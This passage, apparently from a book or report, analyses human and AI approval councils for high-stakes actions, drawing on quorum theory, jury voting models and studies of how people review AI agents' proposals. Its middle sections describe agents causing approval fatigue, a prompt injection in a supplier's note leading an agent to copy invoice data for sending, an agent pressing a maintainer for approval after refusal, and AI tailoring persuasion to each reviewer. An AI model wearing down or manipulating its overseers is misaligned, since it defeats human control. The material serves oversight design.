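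The analysis so far treats every set of f members as equally likely to be compromised. Castro and Liskov assumed that machines fail independently, and recommended giving each one different software, a different administrator and a different master password to make that assumption more plausible. But people on a council usually share an employer with some of the other members. If three members work for the regulator, one order from its director could compromise all three. That may be much more likely than an adversary separately winning over two people in different organisations, yet a council designed for f = 2 would withstand only the latter.

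In *Byzantine quorum systems*, Malkhi and Reiter (1998) replaced the number f with a list of groups that might fail together, such as all the servers in one building or under one administrator. The designer assumes that all members compromised at a given time belong to a single group on the list. The approval rule can then specify which combinations of members are enough, instead of only how many.

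For single actions, no two groups on the list may together include every member. Suppose groups X and Y did. If X is compromised, the members outside X must be able to approve good actions without it. Those members all belong to Y, so if Y is compromised instead, it can approve bad actions by itself. For conflicting actions, Malkhi and Reiter showed that no three groups may together include every member. If the list contains every possible group of f members, these conditions become the earlier limits on council size, n > 2f and n > 3f.

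A council drawn from only two institutions fails the first test if either institution could be compromised as a whole. The Russian-American treaty that Simmons imagined protects both sides against wrong approvals. But either team can block every approval, and any rule that removed this veto would let one team act alone.

Three institutions are enough for single actions, and a rule based on a list of likely failures can work even when no threshold does. Suppose the grid company holds five of the nine seats, the regulator two and a university two, and all of any one institution's members could be compromised together. A designer who only counts members has to assume f = 5. The threshold must then be at least six to stop the company's five members from approving a bad action, and at most four to let the other four approve a good one, which is impossible. A rule that requires a majority of the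 delegates from each of at least two institutions meets both needs. The company cannot act alone, and if it obstructs, the regulator's two members and the university's two can approve without it. The list is more precise because it includes only the likely failures, while f = 5 covers every group of five members, most of which nobody has reason to fear.

The remaining weakness is that one compromised institution can let the council approve conflicting actions, even if the seats are divided three, three and three. The council must be able to act without the university, so the company and the regulator together can approve switching off the north line. It must also be able to act without the regulator, so the company and the university together can approve switching off the south line. If the company is compromised, it can sign both approvals. Changing the threshold doesn't prevent this, because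 the same problem arises under any rule that lets the council act when any one institution is missing.

Adding a fourth institution does help if the rule treats each institution as one voter and requires three of the four to approve. Any two approving groups then have at least two institutions in common, so if only one institution is compromised, the groups still share one that isn't. Like a council of people, a council of institutions needs three members to withstand one compromised member when approving single actions, and four when approvals might conflict.

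A list can leave out joint compromises that its makers didn't know were possible. For example, if the grid company and the university share a login provider, an attacker who breaks into the provider can compromise both at once, but a list that treats them as separate institutions won't include that case. Malkhi and Reiter also point out that anyone who learns which failures a system can survive can work out which ones would defeat it. They describe a variant for data servers that hides the list from users, but it needs at least 5f servers to withstand f faulty ones.

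The members may also disagree about what belongs on the list. The regulator may worry about the company and its supplier acting together, while the company worries about the regulator and a minister. *APBFT* (Jonathan, 2025) studies systems in which each participant keeps its own list. Participants whose lists cover the actual failures can still get the usual guarantees, provided the lists are compatible with one another. A participant who trusted the wrong people may get no protection. Ripple, a payment network, lets participants choose whom to trust, but in practice it gives newcomers a default list and discourages them from changing it, because poor choices could endanger the whole system.

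### Should stopping an action need fewer votes?

Installing firmware on every relay takes time, so the grid council may want a way to stop the work after approving it. Suppose any j members can order a halt. Compromised members should not be able to halt a good action alone, so j must be at least f + 1. Honest members should be able to halt a bad one without any help from the compromised members, so j can be at most n − f:

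f + 1 ≤ j ≤ n − f

For a council of nine that allows for two compromised members, j can be anything from three to seven.

The approval threshold has to lie in the same range, but there is no reason for the two thresholds to be equal. If the council halts a sound update after forty relays, the company loses some time and can resume later, whereas a flawed update that continues permanently damages one relay after another. When a halt does little harm and can be reversed, but the action is harmful and irreversible, it makes sense to choose j near the bottom of the range. Three members are also easier to reach at night than six.

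A halting threshold of three also helps if the adversary is stronger than the designers expected. If six compromised members approve flawed firmware, the three honest members can still stop the installation and save the relays it has not reached. They could not do so if the halting threshold were four.

A three-member halt also lets three members paralyse the council by halting every action. Under the six-of-nine rule alone, blocking an action takes four members, so adding the halt reduces the number of obstructive members the council can withstand from three to two. One remedy would be to let three members halt an action for a day and require a fourth to extend the halt. This would give honest members time to present their evidence without giving three people a permanent veto.

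The system also needs a rule for when six members want an action to continue and the other three want it to stop. Requiring any approving group and any halting group to share an honest member would mean k + j − n ≥ f + 1. For this council, that raises j to six, so stopping would take as many votes as starting. A simpler rule is that a valid halt overrides any earlier approval.

Halting can be risky. If neighbouring relays must run the same version to work together, stopping halfway could be worse than finishing or never starting. A halt, like a refusal, can also do lasting harm when attackers are already inside the network. For actions like these, the council could set j higher or define a halt in advance as "continue to the next safe stopping point".

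## How well do people judge actions that an AI proposes?

The limits on compromised members assume that honest members never make mistakes. Real members do make mistakes, so a designer needs to know how often an honest member approves bad proposals and how often they refuse good ones.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software, which used to ask users for permission before running many commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would replace most of these prompts and reported the results of a trial comparing the two.

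Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command could not run. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. An automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

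Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use of Claude Code, outside the trial. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. Stronger evidence comes from the trial, where testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

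Repeated requests can tire reviewers, a problem engineers call approval fatigue. An agent that decides how many requests to send can tire its reviewers before sending the one that matters. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity both regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and Google DeepMind has anticipated attacks designed to cause it.

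In the trial, using a person as well as the automated check would have added very little, raising the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only six of those, or about 5%. They refused almost 15% of the commands that the check blocked, so the ones it missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its own product. The trial also measured only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which would include the relay firmware, the company still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

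### Is a council vote like a permission prompt?

The testers were busy with other work and none of their own projects was at risk, whereas the grid council meets to decide one thing and its members know that a mistake could be serious. Knowing that there is something to look for probably helps a lot. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, a developer's blog post on scalex.dev, reports on a game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands. Players missed a third of the threats, a bad result but far better than the testers'. The game was not a controlled study, and its author accepts that some of the prompts were ambiguous.

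Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of single commands. A plan is closer than a single command to what a council sees, but a user may reject a plan just because they want the work done another way.

In other respects the council's job is harder. The planted commands were visibly dangerous, while a flaw in firmware may not appear anywhere in the evidence file. A council that has approved hundreds of sound proposals in a row may also have stopped expecting a bad one.

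Asking people less often may not be enough to make them careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40% of the time. The rate ranged from 21% for a public post saying that the user was travelling to 88% for a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

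Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They mostly chose "ask", saw 11 prompts on average instead of 18, and approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Fewer prompts did not make them stricter, although the comparison is imperfect because these participants saw only the kinds of action they had set to "ask".

A harmful action can also look harmless when reviewed by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can't see the problem without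 knowing what went into the file several steps earlier.

Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of them harmful, and showed different groups different approval screens. People who saw only a short description of the action approved 55% of the harmful requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of events reduced it to 32.5%. The best screen contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect, and people who used it approved 24% of the harmful requests.

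The improvement from the log to the linked screen could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. With each screen, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests that depended on a chain of steps.

| Reviewers and what they saw | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: paid testers, a routine prompt during coding work | 86% | Not measured |
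| Hossain and colleagues: volunteers, a short description | 55% | 8% |
| Yan: non-specialists, a plain description of every action | 40% | 6% |
| Hossain and colleagues: volunteers, the instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues: volunteers, the same facts linked together | 24% | 14% |

These rates differ too much for any single number to represent human reviewers. If council members judged as poorly as the testers, a bad proposal would almost certainly get six approvals out of nine. Prepared specialists should do much better, but even the best rate in the table comes from people who had reason to be suspicious, because half of their requests were harmful, whereas the grid council might see one flawed proposal in a thousand. The council could measure its own rate as Anthropic did, by occasionally putting a flawed test proposal to the vote and cancelling it if it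 passes.

### Deference to a confident machine

Unlike a permission prompt, a briefing written by an AI usually recommends an answer. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave people reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. Compared with people who had no chatbot, those who consulted it were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong.

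In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could ask it. When people saw the advice without asking for it, the rate fell from 35% to 1%. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76, and the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

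An unsure council member who doesn't vote makes approval harder to reach, which is a useful safeguard. Advice that makes unsure members confident removes it.

Experts seem to defer to AI less than laypeople do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the studies reporting strong deference had used online workers with no knowledge of the task or stake in it. When experts did a task from their own job, the evidence of deference was much weaker or absent.

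Expertise does not remove the problem, though. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When later ones were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A grid agent with a long record of sound proposals would earn the same kind of trust.

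Training people about AI may not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, tested 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's output. Those who could consult sound AI recommendations scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73% for those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Nobody had to use the AI, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Since every physician had access to AI advice, the trial doesn't show how they would have done without it.

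### What helps people notice a bad proposal?

The volunteers in Hossain's study improved most when they got more facts, but they also took longer to decide. Their median time rose from 16 seconds to between 33 and 39 seconds. Many real prompts give users very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, a user who approves running a setup script also approves whatever code it contains.

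Explanations help if checking them is easier than working out the answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that AI hints improved people's judgment when they made the right answer easy to verify, for instance by directing a reader of a long text to a specific hypothesis. Hints failed when checking them took too much effort. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites Fok and Weld's argument that most explanations fail because they don't let people verify whether the answer is correct.

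*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 101 American radiologists. Those who saw an AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI. But when the diagnosis and the reasoning were both wrong, they followed the AI 30% of the time, about as often as radiologists who saw a wrong diagnosis with little or no explanation. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses followed a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. These figures give little reason to think that step-by-step reasoning made wrong advice easier to reject.

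Showing people evidence may be safer than giving them the AI's verdict. In the fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), some kinds of AI help were the most useful when the AI was right and the most harmful when it was wrong, so they did not improve accuracy overall. The paper suggests that search results and lists of evidence may still be useful when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested "evaluative AI", which sets out evidence for and against an answer, on people reporting illegal online content. Evaluative AI improved their accuracy and their handling of AI errors, but they decided faster with conventional explanations.

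This is a reason to give the grid council a file of test results rather than a summary that ends in "safe to install". Results from a laboratory that ran the firmware on a real relay would be even better, because the agent would not have chosen them.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a clearer display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

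Small errors are the hardest to catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts detected 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. In the study of illegal content, AI suggestions that were nearly right also reduced people's accuracy more than suggestions that were very wrong. A competent adversary would therefore make the bad firmware look almost identical to a good version.

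The effort required to reject a proposal also affects how people judge it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct any error they flagged. A council that requires written reasons only from members who refuse would create the same incentive, so it should require them from everyone or no one. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

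Bonuses combined with instant feedback on each answer helped people reject faulty advice in one of Shaw and Nave's experiments. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that they rejected 42% of it instead of 20%. Council members seldom get such feedback, because nobody finds out whether a refused update would have caused a blackout. Test proposals with known flaws would provide some.

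### How one AI can mislead the whole council

When all nine members of the grid council read the same AI-written briefing, their errors have a shared cause. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research on text labelling in which people made fairly random errors when they worked alone but more systematic errors when they corrected a machine's suggestions. They also warn that agreement between reviewers can make the work look better than it is if the same suggestions influenced everyone.

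An AI-written briefing does not necessarily determine what its readers decide. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial of a chatbot that assisted real medical consultations. The researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had its help from those of physicians who did not, and found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. But these physicians could question and examine the patient themselves, while a council member who knows the firmware only through the agent's summary has no comparable way to check it.

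An AI can also argue with members one at a time. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions with either a person or GPT-4, a model far weaker than today's. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. Without that information, it had no clear advantage over people.

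In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), a Claude model and paid human persuaders tried to influence people taking a quiz. The model was more successful, whether it was arguing for right or wrong answers. Engineers with their professional reputations at stake may be harder to persuade than quiz-takers. But an agent that knows each member's role and past objections could give each of nine members a different reason to approve, and none of them would see what it had told the others.

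Such pressure has already occurred outside persuasion experiments. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that pressed a human software maintainer for approval and was refused.

Even without a shared briefing or any attempt to persuade them, council members may make the same mistake if they each ask the same AI model whether the firmware looks safe, because one blind spot can affect every answer. Using different models only partly reduces this risk. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

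Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. They also found that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself, so an AI adviser may rate a proposal too highly if it comes from an agent built on a related model.

Newer models still share some gaps in knowledge. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google their film questions, the models often answered the easier ones correctly, but all three failed on the hardest, about a character's vehicle in an Italian comedy. Someone who had watched the film could have corrected them. On the grid council, a member who has seen the firmware running on a relay could play the same role.

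## Where should the threshold sit when honest members make mistakes?

An honest member who misses the flaw in the firmware gives the adversary a free vote. He and Yu allow for this by adding two numbers to the limits on compromised members. The first, e, is the largest number of honest members who might wrongly approve the same bad action. The other, u, is the largest number who might fail to support a good action because they refuse it, abstain or answer too late. A bad action can then collect up to f + e votes, so the threshold must be higher than that:

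k ≥ f + e + 1

A good action can rely on the honest members minus u, so the threshold can be no higher than their number:

k ≤ n − f − u

A threshold that meets both conditions exists only if n ≥ 2f + e + u + 1. In a council of nine with two compromised members, e + u can be at most four. If three honest members might wrongly approve and one might fail to support a good action, the only possible threshold is six. If two honest members might fail to support it, no threshold works, because it would have to be at least six and at most five.

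Honest mistakes do not change the limit for conflicting approvals, 2k − n ≥ f + 1, because a member who misjudges the request to switch off the north line still signs only one of the two requests.

He and Yu give an example with invented figures, in which one of seven validators is compromised. If the validators are copies of a single AI model, as many as five might wrongly approve together and two might fail to support a good action. The threshold would have to be at least seven to block the bad action and at most four to let the good one pass, so no threshold works. They suppose that a more varied set of models lowers these numbers to two and one, in which case a threshold of five meets all the conditions.

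### How often would the council of nine be wrong?

All the honest members could misread the same file, so He and Yu attach a probability to each of these numbers. For example, e could be the smallest number that mistaken approvals exceed at most 5% of the time.

To find such numbers for the grid council, suppose each honest member approves 20% of bad actions and 90% of good ones, which makes them slightly better judges than the most successful volunteers in Hossain's study. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, which is optimistic. The two compromised members vote for every bad action and against every good one.

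Under the six-of-nine rule, a bad action then needs four of the seven honest votes. The chance that exactly j of them approve it is

C(7, j) × 0.2^j × 0.8^(7 − j)

where C(7, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from seven. Adding the chances for four, five, six and seven gives 3.3%. A good action needs six of the seven honest votes, and gets them 85% of the time. The same method gives the other figures in this table.

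| Threshold, out of nine | Bad actions approved, two members compromised | Good actions approved, two members compromised | Bad actions approved, all honest | Good actions approved, all honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.8% | 97% | 2.0% | 99.9% |
| 6 | 3.3% | 85% | 0.31% | 99.2% |
| 7 | 0.47% | 48% | 0.03% | 95% |

Two compromised members make a wrong approval about eleven times as likely under the six-of-nine rule. Raising the threshold to seven brings the risk back to about that of an honest council with a threshold of six, but more than half of good actions then fail to get approved.

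With two compromised members, no threshold keeps both error rates below 5%. The designer would have to allow for three mistaken approvals and two missing votes, and the two conditions above contradict each other in that case.

Adding members to the council of nine would help, but one or two are not quite enough, because each new honest member can also make mistakes. With twelve members, two of them compromised, a threshold of seven approves 3.3% of bad actions and 98.7% of good ones. The risk of a wrong approval is the same as with nine members, but far fewer good actions fail. This assumes that the adversary cannot compromise any of the three new members. A threshold of seven is also too low to rule out conflicting approvals. A threshold of eight rules them out, but reduces the share of good actions approved to 93%.

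The honest members don't need to be equally skilled. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) reviews a result about groups that decide by majority and whose members are right more than half the time on average. For a given average, the group is least reliable when all its members are equally good. Four of seven honest votes is a majority, so 3.3% is an upper limit for any mix of honest members who wrongly approve 20% of bad actions on average.

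Larger councils also take more of people's time. Arrhenius and Markström consider a fixed number of working hours that could go to one person or be split among three. In their simplest model, each person starts out no better than a coin toss and improves steadily with study. One person who gets all the hours beats a majority vote of three who each get a third, unless there is enough time for all three to become perfect. The group gains an advantage only if its members learn more than twice as fast together as a person does alone, for example because a geologist can quickly tell a railway engineer which designs won't work. The model leaves out adversaries, who are the main reason not to rely on one person. Still, nine members with twenty minutes each could easily be worse judges than five members with an afternoon each.

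### How would a council know its own error rates?

The 20% and 90% figures are assumptions, and a real council would have to measure its own. He and Yu propose testing a committee of AI validators on cases with known answers, then setting the threshold from cautious estimates of e and u. They suggest repeating the tests about every 30 days, and whenever a model or its tools change.

Testing council members is slow. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of flawed proposals would be approved by more than three honest members, the council would need to review 59 flawed test proposals without this happening once. At one test a week, that takes over a year. More frequent tests would finish sooner, but members would learn to expect flaws and would seem more careful than they usually are.

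He and Yu also warn that an average error rate from routine cases does not hold when an adversary chooses the case. Members might wrongly approve 20% of ordinary flawed updates but 60% of those designed to get past them. The six-of-nine council with two compromised members would then approve about 71% of the designed updates. A company worried about attackers should therefore test its council with proposals written by people trying to fool it.

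### Condorcet's theorem and its reverse

Adding independent judges can make decisions worse. The testers in Anthropic's trial approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. If nine judges with the same error rate voted independently under the six-of-nine rule, the council would approve about 97.6%, more than any one member would alone.

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, concerns majority votes among independent voters who each have the same chance p of being right. If p is more than one half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. That chance instead falls toward zero if p is less than one half.

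Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give a short proof. Take a group with an odd number of voters and add two more. The newcomers can change the result only if the original group was split by a single vote. If the group was right by one vote, both newcomers must be wrong to spoil the decision, which has a chance of (1 − p)². If it was wrong by one vote, both must be right to rescue it, which has a chance of p². A group of n = 2m + 1 voters therefore improves by

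C(n, m) × p^(m + 1) × (1 − p)^(m + 1) × (2p − 1)

The last factor, 2p − 1, determines the sign of this expression because the other factors are all positive. The two newcomers therefore help the group when p is above one half and harm it when p is below one half.

On dangerous commands, the testers were right 13.6% of the time, so the reverse theorem applies to them. But a council also has to judge good actions, which its members may recognise well. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, a study of group decisions in people and other animals, points out that Condorcet's theorem uses one accuracy figure for both. When accuracy differs between them, majority rule can work poorly even for competent voters, and another threshold can make a group of poor judges useful.

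For a large group, the right threshold lies between the share of members who approve a bad action and the share who approve a good one. Suppose the testers would have approved 97% of safe commands, the share of all prompts that Claude Code users approve in ordinary use. A threshold of 50% would then be far too low, because nearly all commands of both kinds would pass. But a council of 100 that required 92 approvals would approve only about 6% of dangerous commands and more than 99% of safe ones.

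This depends heavily on members making errors independently, which is hard to believe of a hundred tired people looking at the same prompt. A council of nine would gain much less even if their errors were independent. With a threshold of eight, it would approve 97% of safe commands, the same as one tester, and 65% of dangerous ones, compared with 86% for one tester. That is still far too many for a power grid. Such a council needs better evidence or better reviewers more than it needs a higher threshold.

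### The best threshold when the two errors differ in cost

When a wrong approval and a wrong refusal do different amounts of harm, the best threshold depends on how much each vote changes the odds that the proposal is sound. In the council of nine with no compromised members, each member approves 90% of sound proposals and 20% of flawed ones, so a yes vote multiplies those odds by 90/20, or 4.5. Each member rejects 10% of sound proposals and 80% of flawed ones, so a no vote divides the odds by eight. Six yes votes and three no votes multiply the odds by 4.5⁶/8³, or about 16.

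If 999 of every 1,000 proposals are sound, the odds that a proposal is sound start at 999 to 1. After a vote of six to three, they are about 16,200 to 1. After a vote of five to four, they are about 450 to 1, because exchanging one yes for one no divides the odds by 36. A threshold of six is therefore best if a flawed proposal does between 450 and 16,200 times as much harm as a sound one does good. A threshold of seven is best if the harm is between 16,200 and about 583,000 times the benefit.

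Sah and Stiglitz found approximate answers to this problem. Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, derived an exact one for members who are independent and equally skilled:

K = (ln β − n ln r) / ln(t / r)

The best threshold is K rounded up to a whole number. In the formula for K, t is a member's chance of approving a good action divided by their chance of approving a bad one, and r is their chance of refusing a good action divided by their chance of refusing a bad one. β is the share of proposals that are bad times the harm of approving one, divided by the share that are good times the loss from refusing one. For the grid council, t is 4.5 and r is 0.125. If a flaw does 10,000 times as much harm as a sound update does good, β is about 10 and K is 5.87, so the best threshold is six.

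Nobody can estimate the harm from a grid failure precisely, but if the company's estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, K changes by only about 0.64, so the best threshold moves by at most one vote.

Sah also showed that when β is greater than one, the best share of votes, K/n, falls as members are added. The grid company needs six of nine votes, or 67%, but with 100 equally skilled and independent members it would need only 59. A rule such as "two-thirds must approve" can therefore be right for a small council and too strict for a large one.

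The formula assumes that members approve good actions more often than bad ones. If they approve bad actions more often, Sah found that the best rule is either to approve everything without a vote or to require every member to approve. Members could make this mistake if an attacker's proposal is more polished than the honest ones. For example, an attacker can forge test results without the few awkward failures that genuine results often contain.

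*The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) derives a more general rule for choices between two options. When members differ in skill, the best rule gives more weight to the votes of better judges, because their votes are stronger evidence. A council could apply this by giving the protection engineer two votes, but an adversary who compromised that engineer would control both.

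Compromised members also narrow the range in which the six-of-nine rule is best. If two members are compromised and vote as harmfully as possible, six is the best threshold when the harm from a flaw is between about 1,080 and 13,000 times the benefit of a sound update. Seven is best when the ratio is between 13,000 and about 102,000. Above that, the council does more harm than good on average at any threshold, and the company would do better never to make such changes by council vote.

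### Is it safer to require every vote?

If all nine members must approve a dangerous action, and all are honest and vote on their own reading of the file, the council would approve only about one in two million bad actions, but also only 39% of good ones.

However, members may vote differently when the rule changes. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies jurors who vote strategically, meaning each considers what must be true for their vote to matter. Under a unanimity rule, one juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror with doubts may reason that, if their vote matters, the others must all have seen convincing evidence of guilt, and may therefore vote to convict too.

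A member of the grid council who suspects a flaw could reason in the same way. Their vote matters only if the other eight approve. If those eight vote on their own readings, then eight readings are favourable and one is unfavourable, and the odds that the firmware is sound are about 21 million to 1. Approving then looks right unless a flaw does more than 21 million times as much harm as a sound update does good.

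But if everyone reasons this way, the eight approvals no longer show that eight people found nothing wrong. Feddersen and Pesendorfer therefore looked for an equilibrium, a pattern of voting in which no juror would gain by changing their own vote. In the grid example, members who find no problem always approve, and members who suspect a flaw approve just often enough that, given eight approvals, a doubtful member has no reason to prefer either vote. If a flaw does 10,000 times as much harm as a sound update does good, doubtful members approve about 43% of the time.

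| Rule, with nine honest members | Bad actions approved | Good actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| All nine must approve; members vote on their own readings | 0.00005% | 39% |
| All nine must approve; members vote strategically | 0.43% | 59% |
| Six must approve; members vote on their own readings | 0.31% | 99.2% |

Strategic voting makes the unanimity rule worse than six of nine on both kinds of error. In the same model, adding members to the council raises the share of bad actions approved under unanimity towards 0.67%. Feddersen and Pesendorfer likewise found that a larger jury under unanimity can be more likely to convict an innocent defendant, and that many other voting rules, including simple majority, lead to far fewer errors of both kinds.

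The six-of-nine rule avoids the problem in this example because six is the best threshold for these stakes. A member's vote changes the outcome only when exactly five of the other eight approve. If the member's own reading is then favourable, the total is six to three and the odds justify approval. If it is unfavourable, the total is five to four and the odds do not justify it. Members who think strategically therefore still do best by voting on their own readings.

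### Do people really vote this way?

The reasoning is subtle, and it's fair to doubt that an engineer with a worrying test result would follow it. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested whether people do, in groups of three and six. Each person had some private information about which of two answers was right, and the groups voted by majority or unanimity rule, with or without deliberating first.

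Under unanimity, many people in the experiment voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. But wrong convictions were less common under unanimity than under majority rule, which contradicts their prediction about group decisions.

Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) makes a theoretical case for unanimity. The paper separately adds two features of real trials to the model, possible mistrials and limited communication among jurors. For each, it identifies conditions under which jurors do best by voting sincerely, on their own view of the evidence. When they do, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule.

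A mistrial matters because a divided jury does not acquit the defendant. If both conviction and acquittal require every vote, one juror's vote can change the outcome when the others all favour conviction or all favour acquittal. A juror with doubts can therefore no longer assume that the others have seen evidence of guilt. The grid council could copy this by sending any proposal with a divided vote back for more tests, and rejecting it permanently only if all nine members vote against it.

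A more direct approach is for the nine members to tell one another what they found before voting, so nobody has to guess what eight approvals would mean. If they agree on how much evidence is enough, they can count the favourable readings and all vote yes if there are at least six. The unanimous vote then gives the same results as a six-of-nine vote without discussion, approving 0.31% of bad actions and 99.2% of good ones.

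This depends on members having similar standards and reporting their findings truthfully. A member who thinks the others are too cautious has a reason to keep quiet about a small anomaly. Feddersen later said that the unanimity rule "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought" (quoted in Chen 2002, *Judging the Jury Vote*).

Even with discussion, unanimity gives every member a veto, which is more dangerous for an approval council than for a jury. The grid company could instead have members share their test results and still require only six votes. Members would then have more evidence, and no single member could block the firmware.

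## What happens when members err together?

The error rates for the council of nine are correct only if honest members make their mistakes independently. If each member wrongly approves 20% of bad actions, at least six of the nine will approve a bad action only 0.31% of the time. Nearly all of the improvement from 20% to 0.31% depends on that independence.

The correlation between two members' errors, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), measures how strongly they tend to err together. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both members always err on the same proposals. If each member approves 20% of bad actions, both would approve 4% of bad actions when ρ = 0 and 20% when ρ = 1. When ρ = 0.3, both would approve 8.8%, which is three-tenths of the way from 4% to 20%.

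### How many independent judges is a council worth?

Suppose nine engineers each estimate how many relays will fail after the firmware update, and the company averages their answers. Some errors are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. If each estimate has an error variance (average squared error) of σ², and every pair of engineers has the same correlation ρ, the average has an error variance of

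σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent estimates would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of members, which is the number of independent judges who would be as informative as the actual, correlated ones:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of nine engineers have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.3, the average of their estimates is about as accurate as the average of 2.6 independent ones. As the number of engineers n grows, the equivalent number of independent engineers m approaches 1/ρ, so adding more engineers can't raise it above about 3.3. If they all rely on the same outdated failure statistics, the error from those statistics stays in the average however many engineers contribute.

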